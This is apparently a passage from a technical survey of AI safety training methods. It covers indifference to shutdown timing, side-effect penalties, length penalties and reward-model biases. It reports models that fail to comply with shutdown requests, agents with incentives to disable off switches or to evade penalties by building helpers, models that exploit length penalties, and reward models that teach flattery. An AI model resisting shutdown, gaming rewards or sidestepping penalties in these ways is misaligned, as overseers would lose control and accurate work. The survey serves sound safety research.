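| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST made every model pay less often, but in the main test all four still paid in about two thirds of their answers or more. The evidence that training models to choose randomly also makes them unwilling to pay is therefore much weaker than the previous version suggested. The models, the questions and the way of answering all changed between versions, so comparing the results doesn't show how much of the earlier effect came from option order.

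DReST does not seem to have simply made the models more random in general. That would push every rate towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% when the gains were small. The DReST models also still behaved sensibly on other questions. They changed the odds in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the work at one length and harmed it at neither, but in only 3% to 8% when it lowered the average score as well as the score at each length. Directly raising the randomness of the untrained Qwen model's answers, within the range where they stayed readable, barely affected its choices.

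The follow-up is also evidence against the stronger claim. An agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would ignore the gain in average score, however large it was. These models paid more often when the gain was larger, so they still gave some weight to lasting longer.

### What the usefulness score leaves out

Thorstad objects that measuring usefulness separately for each length doesn't count what the agent loses by choosing a short one. He compares a useful and neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores that it could choose the longer one.

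If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while one that always chooses the long run gets 100. Both have a usefulness of 1. The first agent's loss can grow without limit as the long run offers more coins.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the average score is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They don't use it because it would require an agent to choose the longer run every time, which is the preference they want to remove. They argue that a deployed agent chooses between odds, so it wouldn't pick run lengths at random. It would act like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, and Thornley argues that such an agent can be very useful. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this claim.

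This answers the objection about random choice, but part of the drawback remains. Suppose the late summary of the legal case scored 100, or 98 if the agent wrote the script first. Writing the script would raise the average score from about 37 to 74, but an agent that satisfied Thornley's condition still wouldn't write it. The designer gives up this gain on purpose, because an agent that accepts a lower score in exchange for more time when the stakes are high may also resist shutdown in those cases.

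### Bad goals and real requests

POST is meant as a safeguard in case training gives an agent the wrong goal. Even an agent that wants only paperclips should not try to affect when it is shut down if it has no preference between run lengths. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good goals because a run's length is easy to observe and the rule is simple, but nobody has yet compared the two in an experiment.

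POST doesn't stop an agent from building other agents if they would help it at every trajectory length. Exact copies would share its lack of preference about when shutdown happens. The agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide them as a way of avoiding shutdown, so people might notice them in time.

In the language-model tests, models read a description of shutdown and made a choice. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more realistic test, which inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and gives the model a way to check that the request is genuine. The seven current models tested, none of them trained with DReST, failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

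DReST might weaken some of the reasons the models gave, such as putting the task first. But on the command-line tasks, the most common reason, given in 39% of refusals, was that the request looked suspicious. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would still have to judge whether a request is real. When Biyani and colleagues removed the way to check this, Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed 4% of real requests on these tasks, but it stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in the data it read. Qwen stopped for none of the fake requests but disobeyed 47.5% of the real ones.

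## When does a penalty create a new incentive?

A designer can rarely list everything that an agent should leave alone. A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention vases in its reward function. One remedy is to subtract a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

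r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b),

where s′ is the state the agent reaches, b is a reference state, d measures how far s′ is from b, and β sets the size of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette should still break eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty. It should walk round a vase if that takes only a few extra steps.

Designers want this penalty to change the best policy, so they give up the guarantee that potential-based terms provide. The penalty can then create new incentives, which depend on b, d and β.

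### The sushi on the belt

The simplest reference is the agent's starting state, which works if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Agents with two of the three penalties tested therefore took the dish off the belt.

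Another reference is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by taking it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this kind of interference. When the task reward is set to zero, only the added term is left. If some policy then scores higher than the default behaviour, the added term gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

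Rewarding the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, by itself, gives it an incentive to prevent changes that would otherwise happen. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent stops it, and a future task will require one of the two states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent gains by stopping the change if there is more than about a 1% chance that the task will require state 0.

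The remedy filters future tasks using a reference state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. If a future task would take n steps from the agent's state and n′ steps from the reference state, the agent earns γ^max(n, n′) for it. This can't exceed γ^n′, which is what the agent earns by following the default, so in a world without randomness no policy earns more from future tasks than the default. With randomness, the reference must have the same random outcomes as the real world. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should accept the breakage on exactly those occasions, and only a simulation can identify them.

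### The vase on the belt

A penalty measured against what would have happened if the agent had never acted creates a different incentive. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

For simplicity, suppose the penalty is 1 for every step on which the vase is broken in one world and intact in the other. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks on step 4. The agent takes it off on step 1, then either leaves it off or puts it back at once. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks on step 6.

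| Reference | Leaves the vase off | Puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 35 |
| Agent never acted | 33 | 48 |
| Agent does nothing for one step | 50 | 50 |
| The same, looking ahead | 49 | 48 |

In the second row, the vase in the reference world is broken from step 4 onwards, so rescuing the vase incurs a penalty on each of the remaining 17 steps. The agent earns more total reward by collecting the 50 and then letting the vase break, which is undoing behaviour and defeats the purpose of the task.

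Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, removed this motive by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized at most once for an effect. But the third row shows that a simple version of this comparison misses delayed effects. Putting the vase back does no immediate damage, and when the vase reaches the end of the belt, doing nothing on that step wouldn't save it. The agent can therefore break it without a penalty.

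In the last row, the program also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting once from the state after its action and once from the reference state, and compares the two futures. The agent now gets a penalty of 1 for the rescue and would get another penalty of 1 for putting the vase back.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a penalty based only on the change in distance since the previous step. As with a potential-based term, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the distance at the end. With the never-acted reference and no discounting, the agent in the example would score 49 for leaving the vase off and 50 for putting it back. This nearly eliminates the gain from putting the vase back, but the agent would still do it.

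### Closing the door

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to undo what it has done. In an example from the 2020 study by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

Suppose the trip is worth 10, the penalty for a broken vase is 2, and the time spent closing the door takes 0.1 off the score. With the one-step comparison and a simulation of the future, the agent loses 2 as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so closing the door doesn't recover the 2. Leaving the door open scores 8 and closing it scores 7.9, or 5.9 if the penalty also counts improvements as changes. With the never-acted reference, the comparison is with an intact vase, so closing the door scores 9.9 and leaving it open scores 8.

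Neither reference handles both the door and the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues recommend combining the never-acted reference with a task reward for every state where the task is complete. In the belt example, if the agent earned 2.5 for each step with the vase intact, instead of 50 once, it would score 50 − 17 = 33 for leaving the vase off the belt and 12.5 − 2 = 10.5 for putting it back.

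Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no state that counts as completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes also has a reason to avoid shutdown, so this correction can bring back the incentive that corrective rewards were designed to cancel.

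They suggest using a causal graph instead. The penalty would not apply to effects that follow from completing the task, such as the vase being intact, but would still encourage the agent to undo its other effects. This requires a clear goal and a correct graph. Naiff and Goel point out that timing also matters. Closing a door a minute after opening it is usually harmless, but reversing a change made years ago may hurt people who have come to rely on it.

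### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the references that involve inaction rely on doing nothing being safe, but in a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna et al. (2018) note that such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The never-acted reference has the same fault if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

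Simulating inaction after each action can also make a safe plan look dangerous. If a robot jumps over a gap, for example, the simulation would have it do nothing to control its landing. Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the agent's actual policy after the action.

A more basic difficulty is that small causes can have large effects. An agent that could predict the weather in detail might find that every movement it makes changes next month's storms. A large penalty would stop it from moving at all, while a small one would let it do real harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, since a movement may change which storms occur without changing how likely storms are overall.

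### Measuring the distance

One measure of distance is how hard it would be to get back to the reference state. If the quickest way back takes N steps, the penalty is 1 − γᴺ, and it is 1 if there is no way back. The penalty is therefore the same whether the agent irreversibly breaks one vase or a hundred, so if an agent has to do something irreversible, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage.

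Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to fix this, takes every possible state x and asks how much harder it has become to reach:

d(s; b) = average over x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where R(s; x) is γᴺ for the quickest route from s to x. In a room with a hundred vases and no discounting, breaking one puts half of all combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, so it costs 0.5. Breaking a second costs another 0.25, but breaking the tenth costs only about 0.001. The penalty therefore does grow with the damage, but an agent that has already broken nine vases has little reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, which would mean specifying some of what the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

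Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the best return the agent could get under the i-th auxiliary reward function after taking action a, and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty applies when the agent becomes better or worse at the auxiliary goals. These don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test, five were enough to stop the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. Damage to the world tends to affect many goals at once, so random goals can stand in for the ones the designer forgot.

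None of these measures distinguishes good changes from bad ones unless the designer builds that distinction in. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty of λ per kilogram of waste. The plant can use either of two reactions to make the same product, worth P. One releases 10 kilograms of oxygen and scores P − 10λ, while the other releases 1 kilogram of poison and scores P − λ. For any positive λ, the plant either produces poison or shuts down.

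### An off switch for a penalty of 1

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that will be switched off if it does nothing cannot pursue any goal afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases its abilities. A penalty for losses alone would not cover this increase.

Even the full penalty can be far too small. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. With γ at 0.996, running forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. The penalty for disabling the switch on the first step should therefore be about 250, since the alternative is shutdown. But Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of only 1. They compute the value of doing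 nothing as if the agent pursues the auxiliary goal from the next step on, when it can still disable the switch, so this value is 249. If the agent also gets its 1 for running while it waits, as their definition implies, the two values are equal and the penalty is zero.

The fix is to simulate several steps of inaction in both cases before comparing them. If the agent disables the switch and then waits, it is still running and can expect 250. If it waits the whole time, it is shut down and can expect nothing. The penalty now reflects the difference between running and being shut down, but calculating it requires a model of the environment.

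Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five small grids. The table shows which agents avoided the unwanted behaviour in each.

| Agent | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off switch | Putting vase back | Stopping a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted reference | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
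| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, never-acted reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, one step, no simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, one step, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, one step, simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The penalty created two of the failures, putting the vase back and stopping the pallet, since the agent without a penalty did neither. The grids did not include a case like the open door, where the agent in the last row would probably fail.

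The 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues gave the same result for the references and also compared distance measures. In a grid where the agent has to move a box, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner permanently, the simple measure of whether the agent can get back to the reference state failed with every reference. Relative reachability and attainable utility succeeded with all of them. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that did best on a hidden score of what the designer wanted. The results therefore show each design at its best, and a designer without such a score might not find the right β.

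Exact versions of these measures don't scale well. The exact calculation in the 2020 study ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation reduced the number of boxes left stuck from 3 to about 1 per episode.

### Building a helper

A penalty on changes in the agent's own abilities doesn't count what other agents can do. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to press a red button eight moves away, and the shortest path to the agent's real goal passes next to the button. With γ at 0.9, the agent's value for the button is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 at the start and 0.9 when it is one move away. If the penalty compares the agent's position with never having acted, walking past the button adds a penalty of up to 0.47 on a single step. If the agent stays where it is and sends a helper, it remains eight moves from the button, and the helper's walk incurs no penalty.

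Naiff and Goel, summarising work by Stuart Armstrong, give two conditions for this to succeed. The agent must not control the helper once it is running, because an agent that could order the helper to press the button would count as close to the button. Building the helper must also not trigger a penalty, so the agent has to restrict the helper in some ways, though Naiff and Goel think these restrictions would be loose.

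Comparing each action with one step of inaction makes the problem worse, because doing nothing then never incurs a penalty. Once the helper is running, the agent can stand still while the helper does anything. Simulating the future at the moment the agent builds the helper catches some of these plans, but it misses a helper that would keep the agent's measured abilities constant in the simulation.

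A penalty for losing abilities is harder to evade, because a helper that wrecks the room also limits what the agent can do there. But a powerful agent may be able to do a lot of damage without losing its own abilities. A measure that compares facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, doesn't depend on who caused a change, so the agent can't evade it by using a helper, but the designer has to choose which facts to compare.

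Another reply is to measure how well the agent could do at its own task instead of at auxiliary ones. The penalty would then apply directly to what an agent gains by seeking power to do its task better. It would no longer apply to breaking a vase unrelated to the task, though, and the agent might still build a helper that restrains it just enough to keep the measurement steady. Nayebi's caution component, described in an earlier section, extends attainable utility preservation to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, so this objection matters for newer designs too.

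### How large should the penalty be?

In the tests by Turner and colleagues, the agent never reaches its goal if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent receives a penalty of λ along with the goal's reward of 1.

A cautious designer might start with a very large penalty weight, λ, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the values of λ at which the agent is both useful and safe. Suppose a safe plan earns 5 and has an impact of 2, a harmful plan earns 12 and has an impact of 5, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent picks the safe plan only if λ is between about 2.33 and 2.5. If the designer lowers λ from 3 to 2, the agent goes from doing nothing to doing harm. If the harmful plan earned 13, no λ would make the agent choose the safe one.

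### Shorter answers

Language models that reason step by step often write far more than they need to, and a common remedy is to penalize length. Length is simpler to measure than what the penalties above target, but designers still have to choose a reference length and the size of the penalty.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on maths problems. The basic reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in an invalid format. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The averages cover four test sets, including MATH500 and AIME, which is the hardest of the four. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes.

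| Training | Average accuracy | MATH500 | AIME | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.9% | 83.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| Cut off at 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 81.8% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| Cut off at 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 1,646 |
| Penalty relative to other attempts | 54.7% | 78.1% | 28.1% | 3,085 |
| Bonus for staying under 8,192 tokens | 60.2% | 85.6% | 31.5% | 4,509 |
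| Bonus with a limit that depends on difficulty | 60.3% | 84.2% | 34.2% | 3,520 |

Cutting answers off treats a long correct answer as wrong. This mostly affects hard problems, because their answers tend to be longer. More than 75% of the original model's answers on AIME exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. The same penalty may suit an easy problem but be far too large for a hard one.

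The relative penalty compares the length of each correct answer with the average length of several attempts at the same problem. It did the most harm on the easier problems. Liu and colleagues found that the model exploited the penalty by giving overly short answers, and that accuracy during training fell at first while the total reward rose.

Part of the reason may be that the model can change the average length its answers are compared with. The penalty depends on how many standard deviations an answer's length is from that average, so in a pair of answers with 1,000 and 800 tokens, the shorter one gains exactly as much as it would in a pair with 100 and 80. However short the answers become, the model can still gain by making them shorter.

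The bonus in the last two rows uses a length limit that doesn't depend on the other attempts. A correct answer under the limit earns an extra 0.5, and making it even shorter earns nothing more. A long correct answer keeps its full reward of 1, so it always scores higher than a short wrong one. The last method sets separate limits for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training.

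A bonus of this size can still favour worse answers. Suppose a long attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a short one 65%. The long attempt earns 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 on average, and the short one earns 1.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.8. Accuracy nevertheless rose in the tests, although some of the improvement may come from extra maths training that the original model didn't have. A variant of the last method shortened a 32-billion-parameter model's answers by 38% and lowered its average accuracy from 80.95% to 79.83%.

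The small model also reasoned differently as its answers got shorter. Backtracking, where the model abandons a line of thought and tries another, fell from over 30% of its reasoning steps to just above 10%, while it checked its work about as often as before. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model mainly cut useless repetition.

### Subtracting a bias from a learned reward

Most requests have no correct answer to check against, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. The developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. If people tend to favour longer or flattering answers, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores, and a language model trained on its scores learns to pad and flatter.

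A length penalty can cancel the reward for useful detail along with the bias toward long answers, because longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose bias adds 1 point to the score for every 100 extra words, and in the data those words also come with an average of 1 point of real quality. A designer who fits a line to scores and lengths will find a slope of 2 points per 100 words and subtract it. Adding 100 useful words then earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the model gains nothing by adding a useful explanation. To separate the two effects, the designer needs pairs of answers that differ only in length, such as the same answer with and without padding.

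Even exactly cancelling one bias can make the model's choices worse if that bias was offsetting another. In this example, again with invented numbers, a user has made a mistake, and the model can either agree in 50 words or correct the user in 150.

| | Agrees | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 2 | 3 |
| Bias towards flattery | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bias towards length | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Learned score | 4 | 4.5 |
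| Score without the length bias | 3.5 | 3 |

The original score is higher for the better answer because the bias towards length happens to offset most of the bias towards flattery. Once the designer subtracts the length bias, the model learns to agree with the user's mistake. The change would still pass a test that measured only answer length.
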